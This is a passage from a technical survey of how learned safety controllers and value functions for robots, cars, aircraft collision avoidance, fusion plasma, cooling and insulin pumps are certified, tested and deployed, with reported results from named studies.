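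This approach is a form of scenario optimisation, which imposes a condition on a random sample instead of on infinitely many cases and bounds the share of all cases that violate it. Lin and Bansal's earlier method, in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), raised δ until no failures remained in the sample, so a single failing state with a high learned value could eliminate most of the set.

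Their main example has three cars that move at constant speed and must steer to avoid colliding, with nine state variables in total. The set with no observed failures had a volume of 0.56 and a guaranteed safety level of 99.999 per cent. Accepting some failures increased the volume to 0.81 but reduced the safety level to 99.974 per cent, which raises the share of starting states that may fail from 1 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000. Whether the larger set is worth the added risk depends on the application.

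Lin and Bansal reach the same inequality through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose 99 runs all stayed safe. If the next starting state comes from the same distribution, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to be the worst. The next run can fail only if it is the worst, so it fails with probability at most 1 in 100. This figure is an average over all the test samples the engineer might have drawn. To obtain a bound with confidence 1 − β, they use the full distribution of the safe share, a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. They also prove that, in general, conformal prediction of this kind reduces to scenario optimisation.

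An engineer who tries many values of δ and keeps the best one runs many tests, any of which could pass by luck. If the engineer fixes 1,000 values in advance, the probability that at least one resulting bound is wrong is at most 1,000β. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the value Lin and Bansal use, this limit is 10⁻¹³.

A poor value function can lose most of its safe set in this process, even if its policy is good. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the value function on the outcomes of simulated runs, giving cautious errors a thousandth of the weight of unsafe ones. The final test needs fresh states. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the certified volumes were:

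| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The certificate applies to one policy, over a fixed horizon, under the simulated dynamics. It does not cover a task controller that determines the states at which that policy takes over. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Drawing disturbances at random would not replace worst-case analysis, because random draws may almost never produce the worst gust. Feng and colleagues use the same certification procedure to obtain the verified volumes they report for their solver, so these are also statistical guarantees.

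### Proving a property between the tested states

A proof has to rule out failures at untested states, which requires a limit on how fast the learned function can change. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses such a limit, the network's Lipschitz constant, to bound its lowest output over a box of inputs. Suppose a network has one input x and Lipschitz constant 4, and its output is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The output at x = 0.5 could be as low as −1. If the engineer evaluates the network at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and gets 0.9 each time, the output can't fall below 0.4 anywhere in the interval, so five evaluations prove that it is positive. With six inputs, the same spacing along each axis takes 5⁶ = 15,625 evaluations, and a network with a larger Lipschitz constant needs finer spacing.

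The same idea can bound the error of a learned safety value function. If the learned function fits the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to within ε at every state and is exact at the end of the horizon, its value is wrong by at most ε times the remaining time. For example, an error of 0.1 m/s over five seconds changes the margin by at most half a metre. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) develops formal error bounds for learned reachable sets. The engineer still has to prove that the function fits the equation to within ε at every state, and low training error at sampled states does not prove this.

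Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify one small ball of states at a time. They first train a policy to reach a target safely, using a discount that multiplies the margins themselves. A positive factor cannot change the sign of a margin, so the exact solution has the correct safe set for any discount, although the trained network may still be wrong. To certify a ball, they simulate the policy from its centre without disturbances and record the inputs. If the machine applies the same inputs from another state in the ball, after t steps it can be at most

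Δ_t = L^t · r + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) · L_w · w_max

away from the simulated trajectory. Here r is the radius of the ball, L and L_w are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the disturbance, and w_max is the largest disturbance. If the simulated trajectory stays far enough from failure at every step and reaches far enough into the target, every state in the ball is safe. With L = 1.1 and no disturbance, a ball of radius 0.1 grows to 0.42 after 15 steps and to 1.7 after 30, so long horizons quickly use up the margin. A second version of the check solves a convex optimisation problem for the worst state at each step, which is slower but less conservative.

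Li, Lee and colleagues tested the method on a two-drone race with twelve state variables and a highway overtaking problem with ten. Both checks ran about ten times per second. In simulation with random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9 per cent of sampled states in the learned set for the drone race and 99.2 per cent for the highway problem. In both problems, it succeeded from all sampled states in the certified set.

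The time needed to check each ball grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, covering the space with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 32 balls in two dimensions and about 750 billion in twelve. At ten balls per second, checking the twelve-dimensional space would take more than 2,000 years. Li, Lee and colleagues avoid covering the whole region during operation by checking only the ball around the current state. The controller needs a fallback whenever that check fails.

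### Proving a property with a network verifier

A network verifier uses the internal structure of a network instead of one Lipschitz constant. Many networks consist of neurons that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If z is positive throughout a region, the neuron outputs z, and if z is negative throughout, it outputs zero. Otherwise the verifier has to consider both cases. For example, suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so adding the two limits gives an upper bound of 2. Splitting the range at zero shows that only one term is positive at a time, so the true maximum is 1.

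With m undecided neurons there are up to 2^m cases, although a good solver can rule out many at once. The verifier therefore needs no grid, and the computation it requires does not depend directly on the state dimension. But larger regions leave more neurons undecided, and functions of many variables usually need bigger networks. Splitting the region into smaller boxes leaves fewer neurons undecided in each box, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the state dimension.

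Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, use such a verifier to certify a learned Q-function. With non-negative values meaning safe, they check two conditions:

- if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then x is not a failure state
- if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then some input u′ gives Q(f(x, u), u′) ≥ 0

Together, these conditions guarantee that a machine that starts with a permitted input always has another at the next step. The guarantee does not require the Q-function to equal the exact safety value, so errors from the training discount no longer matter if both conditions hold. To check the second condition, Li, Hu and colleagues train a policy network to propose u′. If its choice always satisfies the condition, a suitable input always exists. The solver searches for a state and input that violate either condition, and any counterexample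 goes back into training.

In an ordinary network, these corrections shrink the safe set to little or nothing. Li, Hu and colleagues instead multiply the outputs of two small networks, one for the state and one for the state and input together. The two networks have 128 hidden neurons in total. On four tasks, including a unicycle and a robot arm, the verified sets ranged in size from 0.47 to 0.69, while the ordinary network had no verified set on any task.

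These proofs cover every state in the verified sets, but the systems are small enough that grid solvers can already handle them. Each has between three and six state and input variables combined, and the robot arm has four state variables. The filter is model-free during operation, when it evaluates Q without predicting the next state, but the verifier needs the equations of motion because the second condition contains f. Three of the four test systems, including the arm, have linear dynamics, which are easy for the solver to encode.

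### Neural certificates for random disturbances

When disturbances are random, a neural network can represent the function B of a barrier certificate. Researchers often call such functions supermartingale certificates, after supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value is never higher than the present one. The learner-verifier framework of Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, which *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites, trains a network and then searches for states that violate the certificate's condition. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach beyond safety to requirements over infinite time, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station.

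A verifier can check the condition at every state by testing grid points with a margin that covers the gaps between them, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for their Lyapunov function. For the heated room, with Lipschitz constants of 2 for B and 0.96 for the dynamics, the margin is 3.92 times the greatest distance from any state to a tested point. If the condition holds with 0.01 to spare, the points must be about 0.005 °C apart, so covering the range from 19 to 21 °C takes about 390 points. With four variables, the same spacing takes 23 billion points. The verifier also has to bound the expected value at each point, because a neural network's average output over the noise usually has no simple formula.

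Another option is to monitor the certificate while the machine runs, as *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes. A monitor only has to consider the states the machine visits, so it avoids the grid, but it can detect a problem only after the machine has reached the affected states.

### Training so that errors fall on the cautious side

If a learned value function is always too low, it can make the machine unnecessarily cautious but cannot label an unsafe state safe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train a network W(x, τ), where τ is the time remaining, to satisfy two conditions:

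W(x, τ) ≤ l(x)

max over u of ∇W · f(x, u) ≥ ∂W/∂τ wherever W ≥ 0

The second condition means that the best control can keep W from falling. A machine that starts with W ≥ 0 can therefore keep W ≥ 0, and by the first condition its safety margin also stays non-negative. For the braking car, W = d − v²/12 satisfies both conditions, because full braking makes W rise at v/3. At 20 m/s, this function requires a distance of 33 m, although the car can stop in 25 m. The function d − v²/20 would require only 20 m, but it violates the second condition because it falls even under full braking.

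The network's output layer enforces the first condition, up to a slight smoothing of the margin. Training rewards the network for labelling more states safe and penalises violations of the second condition. A separate search finds the worst violations and adds them to the training data. Most neural solvers instead minimise the squared error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which penalises errors in both directions equally. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a Lipschitz function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be wrong, because the equation need not hold at the function's kinks. When such a function is wrong, its values are too high. When they trained their own network on the equation alone, the share of the true safe set it missed fell from 0.9 to 0.7 per cent, but it labelled some unsafe states safe and 0.14 per cent of its runs collided.

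The network also takes nearby obstacles as input, so it does not need retraining when they move. For a simulated car with three state variables, training took 5.2 hours and preparing a new scene took at most 10 ms. In nine types of scene, the network recovered between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent of the true safe set, with no collisions. It labelled no unsafe state safe, to within the accuracy of the reference grid. Each of six competing methods labelled some unsafe states safe or had collisions in some scenes. In more crowded scenes, where the network had to merge obstacles, it labelled some unsafe states safe.

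Jang and Xiao's network was tested on a quadrotor with ten state variables. Depending on the scene, 0.004 to 0.16 per cent of runs from states it classified as safe ended in a collision, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 per cent for a neural solver trained separately for each scene. In rooms with densely packed obstacles, however, the network recovered only 79 per cent of a reference set of safe states.

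They also applied Lin and Bansal's test to the car, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. In scenes with 36 obstacles, one competing method's recovered share dropped from 94 to 66 per cent, while theirs stayed at 98 per cent. The test removes fewer states when a network already errs on the side of caution. Their test used 75,683 runs, which matches an older formula, 2(ln(1/β) + 1)/ε. If no runs had failed, 36,823 would have been enough.

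None of this is a proof for the trained network. Jang and Xiao write that "No formal soundness is asserted," and they name formal verification as future work. Their theorem requires the second condition to hold at every state the network labels safe, but for the quadrotor network it fails at roughly 3 to 7 in 100,000 of those states.

### Equations, simulators and logged runs

The checks need different information about the machine:

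| Check | What it covers | Information about the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Random test runs | Average failure rate over the starting distribution | A simulator, or new runs on the machine |
| Certified balls | Every state in the balls checked | A simulator, bounds on how fast the dynamics change and on the disturbance |
| Verified Q-filter | Every state and input in the verified set | Equations that the solver can encode |
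| Neural supermartingale certificate | Failure probability from every state in the region checked | Equations and the noise distribution |
| Jang and Xiao's network | No proof; test runs give a statistical bound | Equations for training, a simulator for testing |

Logged runs alone are not enough for any of the proofs, because a finite log leaves gaps between recorded states. The sampling rule can work from logged runs without equations or a simulator, but only if the runs are independent and come from the current controller under the conditions of future use. An engineer who retrains the controller after a failure has to restart the count from zero, because the new policy can lead the machine to different states.

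## Physical robots and systems in service

When a controller is trained in a simulator, the simulator's errors first show up on the physical machine. Laboratory trials last minutes or hours, with people watching, and researchers usually count every failure. Systems in regular use run for years, but their operators publish far less about failures.

### Preparing for errors in the simulator

Measuring the machine more carefully can reduce these errors. Chuang and colleagues did this for a robot hand with 16 motorised joints. They mounted a single motor on a pendulum test bench, fitted a model of its friction and electrical behaviour, and used that model for all 16 joints. They also played the same movement on the real hand and in the simulator, and used the time shift between the two recordings to set the delays.

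The researchers randomised the simulator to cover the remaining error. The hand's friction, masses or motor strengths could change between training episodes, and the simulator pushed the object at random and delayed or dropped commands. The friction coefficient at the fingertips ranged from 0.3 to 1.2. The policy never received this coefficient, so it had to learn movements that worked across the range.

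Randomisation prepares a policy for typical errors, but it rarely produces the worst one. Suppose six numbers describe a push on a robot, three for the force and three for the point where it acts, and the robot falls only if each number lies in the worst tenth of its range. Only one random push in a million would make it fall, so the policy may never learn to resist that push. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore train a second network, the adversary, to choose each disturbance so that the robot falls. The adversary replaces the minimum over the disturbance w in the recursion for robust safety.

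In tests that pulled a physical four-legged robot sideways with increasing force, a policy trained with random disturbances withstood between 43 and 72 N, depending on the direction. A policy trained against an adversary withstood between 100 and 150 N. Holding one fixed stance withstood more, between 140 and 174 N, but the robot cannot walk while holding it.

A trained adversary still gives no guarantee, because it may not find the worst disturbance either. *MAGICS* (2024) improves the training procedure, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes the improved procedure as converging to a local minimax solution. At such a solution, neither the controller nor the adversary can gain by changing its strategy slightly, but a very different attack might still succeed. In a hardware test of *MAGICS*, a four-legged robot stayed upright for 25 seconds while a person tugged it with a peak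 force above 120 N.

### Walking robots

A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 36 state variables. Twelve describe the position, orientation and motion of its trunk, and the other 24 are the angle and speed of each joint. Even a grid with only two points per axis would have 69 billion points. According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier safety filters for legged robots therefore used simplified models that hold only near a normal walking gait, and they could fail once a push moved the robot away from that gait.

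Their gameplay filter uses the full 36-variable model. Before it accepts an action from the walking policy, it runs a short simulation in which the robot

- takes the proposed action
- switches to the learned safety policy
- suffers the adversary's worst pushes throughout

The filter allows an action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. This is model predictive shielding with an adversary added. A single simulation is enough only if the adversary applies the worst-case push, because a policy that survives that push also survives the others. The learning algorithm does not use the robot's equations, but the filter runs a simulator built on the manufacturer's model in training and in operation.

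During training, Nguyen and colleagues applied forces of up to 50 N to the trunk and counted it as a failure if any part other than a foot touched the ground. They then tested two commercial robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2, without any training on hardware. The value-based filter in the table intervenes when a learned Q-function falls below a threshold.

| Test | Controller | Runs without a fall |
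|---|---|---|
| S40, tugs | Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 |
| | With value-based filter | 4 of 10 |
| | With gameplay filter | 7 of 10 |
| S40, irregular terrain | Walking policy alone | 5 of 10 |
| | With value-based filter | 5 of 10 |
| | With gameplay filter | 10 of 10 |
| Go2, tugs | Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 |
| | Manufacturer's own controller | 7 of 10 |
| | With gameplay filter | 8 of 10 |

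The people pulling the S40 often exceeded the 50 N limit, and the peak force was at least 52.7 N in each of the three failed runs with the gameplay filter. The filtered Go2 fell only at forces above 100 N and once withstood 215 N. Its ten clean runs on irregular terrain are encouraging because the simulator had contained no such terrain, but ten is a small sample. The filter also slowed the robot, which took 41 seconds on average to cross the terrain, compared with 16 seconds in the successful runs without a filter.

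On the Go2, the filter succeeded in eight of ten runs and the manufacturer's controller in seven, a difference too small to show which is better with so few runs. Most of the filter's apparent benefit on that robot comes from comparing it with a weak walking policy, which fell at pulls as low as 15 N. Nguyen and colleagues warn against fine comparisons because nobody can repeat a tug by hand exactly.

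The gameplay filter relies on the robot being able to stay safe once it reaches its target, which is easy if the target is a stable stance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a harder target on the Go2, the far side of a 25 cm gap. A filter trained only to reach the far side without failing often got the robot across, but the robot could then fall on landing or while steadying itself. The paper's filter, which also requires the robot to stay safe after it arrives, had a clearly higher success rate. In the simulated tests, an adversary pushed the robot's trunk with up to 30 N in any direction, partly to prepare for differences between the simulator and the real robot.

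*Turning Safety into Competence* uses an opponent as the disturbance instead of a push. In its touchdown game, the robot's policy takes 62 numbers as input and outputs 12, and its safety policy trains against another player that tries to make it fail. A worst-case disturbance is realistic here because an opponent, unlike a wet road, reacts to what the robot does.

### A full-sized car near the limit of grip

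Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, put a learned safety value function on a full-sized electric car. Their car model has the same eight state variables as that of Dallas and colleagues, and they trained the network with the backward solver of Feng and colleagues. The network also receives the shape of the track edges ahead, the road's friction coefficient and the strength of the disturbance. One network can therefore cover many tracks and road surfaces, but the friction coefficient has to come from an outside source.

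At each step, the filter uses the car model to predict the next state for each of 129 inputs. Among the inputs that keep the value high enough, it applies the one closest to the driver's command. If there are none, a learned recovery policy takes over. The system therefore uses an explicit model in both training and driving.

A professional driver then tried to leave a marked corridor on a dry test surface. The car never left it, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and with sideways and braking forces close to 1 g. The filter changed the driver's command 84 per cent of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way to the driver. An automatic racing controller also drove timed laps. On an oval, the average lap took 18.1 seconds with a network trained only on other tracks, compared with 18.4 seconds with one trained on the test site's own layouts.

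In simulations with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, the car stayed inside the corridor as long as the assumed value was within about 0.1 of the truth. An error of 0.2 in either direction sent it out of the corridor in at least 40 per cent of runs, and an error of 0.3 in about 90 per cent. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimating the coefficient was much worse than underestimating it. Assuming 0.92 led to failure in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent when assuming 0.52.

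A cautious estimate of friction can, surprisingly, cause failures. Underestimating the brakes is safe for the braking car, because it starts braking earlier and stops short. But a car in a bend has to combine steering and speed, and Sahin and colleagues found that commands suited to a slippery road can take a car with good grip out of the corridor. When they took the lowest value over a 10 per cent band of friction coefficients instead of relying on a single estimate, no simulated run failed.

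The tests on the real car used assumed friction coefficients from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92. The filter kept the car within the corridor, but the simulated failures begin just outside that range, and the real-car tests did not cover those values. The car's measured acceleration also differed from the model's prediction by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, so the filter tolerated a substantial error of another kind. The corridor rule applies only to the car's centre of gravity, so a car with half its width over the line would still count as inside.

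### A robot hand

Model-free learning looked most promising for tasks with many contacts, and the robot hand of Chuang and colleagues provides evidence from hardware. The joint angles and speeds, together with the held object's position, orientation and motion, make up at least 44 state variables. The hand has to move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass into one requested pose after another without dropping it, sometimes with the palm facing down.

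Both the task policy and the safety filter trained entirely in simulation, one pair per object. For each step until the object falls, a filter that corrects the task policy's 16 outputs by δ earns

1 / (1 + w|δ|²/16)

The filter receives a reward of 1 for a step it leaves uncorrected and less for one it corrects heavily, so it learns to keep hold of the object while interfering as little as possible. A small weight w lets it intervene freely. Training the filter took about four hours per object, compared with 28 hours or more for the task policy.

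The physical tests covered 4,800 goals at six wrist orientations and lasted 13.3 hours. One version of the policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system and the other from a depth camera on the wrist.

| Position of the object from | Filter | Drops in 1,200 goals | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 16 | 95.2% |
| | Yes | 4 | 91.5% |
| Wrist camera | No | 88 | 71.8% |
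| Wrist camera | Yes | 46 | 66.7% |

With motion capture, the average time between drops rose from 12 minutes to 50. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, they would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 only about 1 per cent of the time, so this is much better evidence than ten runs of a walking robot. However, safety-critical machines need a far lower failure rate than one drop every 50 minutes.

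The camera results show a second kind of gap, in estimating the object's position. Of the 46 drops that remained with the filter, 40 involved the wineglass. Chuang and colleagues compared the camera policy's position estimates with motion capture and found occasional large errors for the wineglass and the knife that had not appeared in simulation. Randomising friction and motor strength does not correct these errors.

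Chuang and colleagues also trained filters based on the safety value function. In simulation with the rubber duck, the task policy alone dropped the object on 9.1 per cent of goals. Their own filter cut this to 4.5 per cent and reached 91 per cent of goals. The best-known smooth form of the value-based filter had a similar drop rate but reached only 82 per cent of goals. A version that switches abruptly to a fallback reached 79 per cent and dropped the object almost as often as the policy with no filter. Many drops begin when a finger moves slightly and a grip that seemed firm slips. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this favours a filter that corrects every action a little over one that must predict the slip in time. Nobody compared either kind with a filter that uses the equations of contact, so the results show that model-free learning can work on this task, but not whether it works better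 than a model-based filter.

The filter did not help with every task. When the hand was on a moving arm, the object stayed in place in 32 of 40 trials without the filter and 38 of 40 with it. But when the arm had to pick up a rubber duck and set it upright, the success rate fell from 7 in 10 without the filter to 3 in 10 with it. Neither the policy nor the filter had been trained on picking up objects.

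### Filters that see through a camera

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from an open bag, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to write as a formula. A latent safety filter handles them with a learned world model made of two networks. An encoder network compresses each image of the scene into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and a second network predicts the next z from the current z and the action. A reinforcement learner then trains inside the world model, applying the safety recursion to z instead of the physical state.

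The method needs no equations or hand-built simulator, but it is still model-based because the learner finds out what an action does only from the world model's predictions.

*AnySafe* (2025) applies such a filter to a Franka robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. Each camera image contains about 179,000 numbers. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories of the real arm, 300 steered by a person and 1,000 produced by random actions. The user provides an image of the objects in a place they must not go, and another network, trained on 300 labelled trajectories, measures how closely the current scene resembles that image. The same filter can therefore enforce many constraints without retraining.

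A robot can collect data through random actions when the worst outcome is a scattered pile of small objects, but a car could not safely do the same. If the recordings leave out dangerous situations, however, the world model's predictions about them are guesses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can then wrongly predict a harmless outcome. The filter accepts the action, and it may miss even kinds of failure that it was trained to recognise.

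Data from several robots might fill some of these gaps. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter on four two-armed robots and found that it reduced collisions on a fifth, which it had never controlled. The filter describes each link of the arms separately, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. They tested it only in simulation, without real cameras or arms.

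### Evidence from regular use

A long service record is weaker evidence than it seems when failures are rare, because a fleet may fly for years without an accident even if its new warning system does nothing. Companies also choose what to publish, and they report energy savings more readily than how often an operator had to step in. There is seldom a matched group of machines running the old controller under the same conditions. Each of the cases below also kept conventional safeguards around the main controller, so a good record can't be credited to that controller alone.

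### Aircraft collision avoidance

The strongest case for grids is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to the existing airliner system, TCAS. Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process in which collisions carry a very large penalty and unnecessary alerts a small one. They solve it by dynamic programming on a grid and store the results in a table. During flight, the system looks up the expected penalty for each possible advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", and gives the pilot the one with the lowest.

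A full description of two aircraft would need far too many variables for a table. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advice, so its designers could replace the entire horizontal geometry with one number, the time until the aircraft come too close horizontally. The other variables are the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds and the current advisory. Sensor noise adds no dimensions to the table, because the system averages the stored costs over the states that are likely given the noisy readings. With several intruders, the system evaluates each separately and combines the costs instead of solving one larger problem.

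The version for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also give horizontal advice, and an early form of it used seven variables:

- the distance and direction of the other aircraft
- its relative heading
- the speeds of both aircraft
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The grid had seven variables, more than the usual limit of six, and about 120 million points. The designers kept it to that size by using only nine values for the time and five for the advisory, with an average of 19 for each of the other variables. The table stored a number for each of the five possible advisories at every point, about 600 million in all. It took more than 2 GB, too much for the avionics of the time.

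Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of time and previous advisory, which reduced the storage by a factor of about a thousand. They trained the networks to reproduce the table's numbers, so the advice still came from dynamic programming. But a network can give wrong answers between the points that have been checked. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, an early network verifier. They proved several properties, including that the score for "no advisory" stays within a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Such a proof covers the network's output at one instant and doesn't establish that two aircraft will stay apart over the following minute.

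In 2015, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a vertical advisory is safe, and found entries in a development version of the original table that violated them. A grid method minimises expected cost under an assumed model of how pilots and intruders behave, so even an exact solution can give advice that is unsafe in the worst case.

RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. Standard-setters could accept this approach partly because a table is fixed before take-off and anyone can inspect it entry by entry. The system also acts only after air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep the aircraft apart.

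### Fusion plasma and cooling plant

Reinforcement learning has controlled physical systems for which a grid would be infeasible. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic coils, and the plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds. In 2022 a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. Ten thousand times a second, the network took 92 measurements as input and set the voltages of 19 coils. The learning algorithm was model-free, but it trained the network in a simulator based on the known physics of magnetic fields. The network then controlled the real machine without further training.

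A conventional controller created the plasma and handed it over to the network at a chosen moment, and each discharge lasted only a few seconds. During training, the team penalised the network for entering conditions in which they did not trust the simulator. A failed discharge on a small research machine wastes some time, whereas the same failure in a power plant could damage the reactor wall.

In 2024 a team led from Princeton used a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid tearing instabilities, which can end a discharge. They trained it on a model fitted to earlier discharges, because nobody has equations that predict tearing fast and accurately enough. The result comes from an experimental campaign at a research facility, not from a plant in routine operation.

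Data-centre cooling is closer to regular use. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible settings on energy use, and chose among those that met the operators' safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction again, and staff could return to conventional control at any time. Google put the average energy saving at about 30 per cent. In trials with the equipment maker Trane, reported in 2022, DeepMind's learned controller saved about 9 per cent of energy at one commercial building and about 13 per cent at another.

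Temperature changes slowly, so a conventional controller usually has minutes to correct a bad setting. That makes cooling an attractive place to try a learned controller, but the results are a poor guide to braking or flight, where a conventional controller may take over too late. The 2018 system was also not strictly model-free, because it used networks to predict the outcome of each setting.

### Insulin delivery

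An automated insulin system measures glucose under the skin every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Insulin keeps acting for hours after delivery, and the pump cannot remove it. A person may therefore be heading for a dangerous low while their glucose is still normal, just as the braking car can be unable to stop in time while the road ahead is still clear.

US regulators approved the first automated insulin delivery system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Widely used products rely on conventional feedback or on predictive control with a simple model of how glucose responds to insulin. Safeguards around the algorithm limit the dose, suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling, sound alarms, and return to preset delivery if the sensor fails. Most products require the user to announce meals.

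Unlike the other cases, this one has proper comparison groups. In a six-month trial published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to either Control-IQ, a predictive system, or a sensor with an ordinary pump. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 per cent in the other group. This is strong evidence of benefit, although dangerous lows are too rare for a trial of that size to measure their frequency well.

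There is much less evidence for reinforcement learning. Most studies use simulated patients, often from a simulator that US regulators accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of insulin algorithms. In 2023 a Chinese team published a first clinical test of a learned dosing policy, in which doctors oversaw the doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In 2024 researchers at the University of Virginia tested a neural network on 15 adults against the predictive controller it had been trained to imitate, and the two kept glucose in range for a similar share of the time. The network needed much less computation, but the controller that supplied its training examples was model-based.
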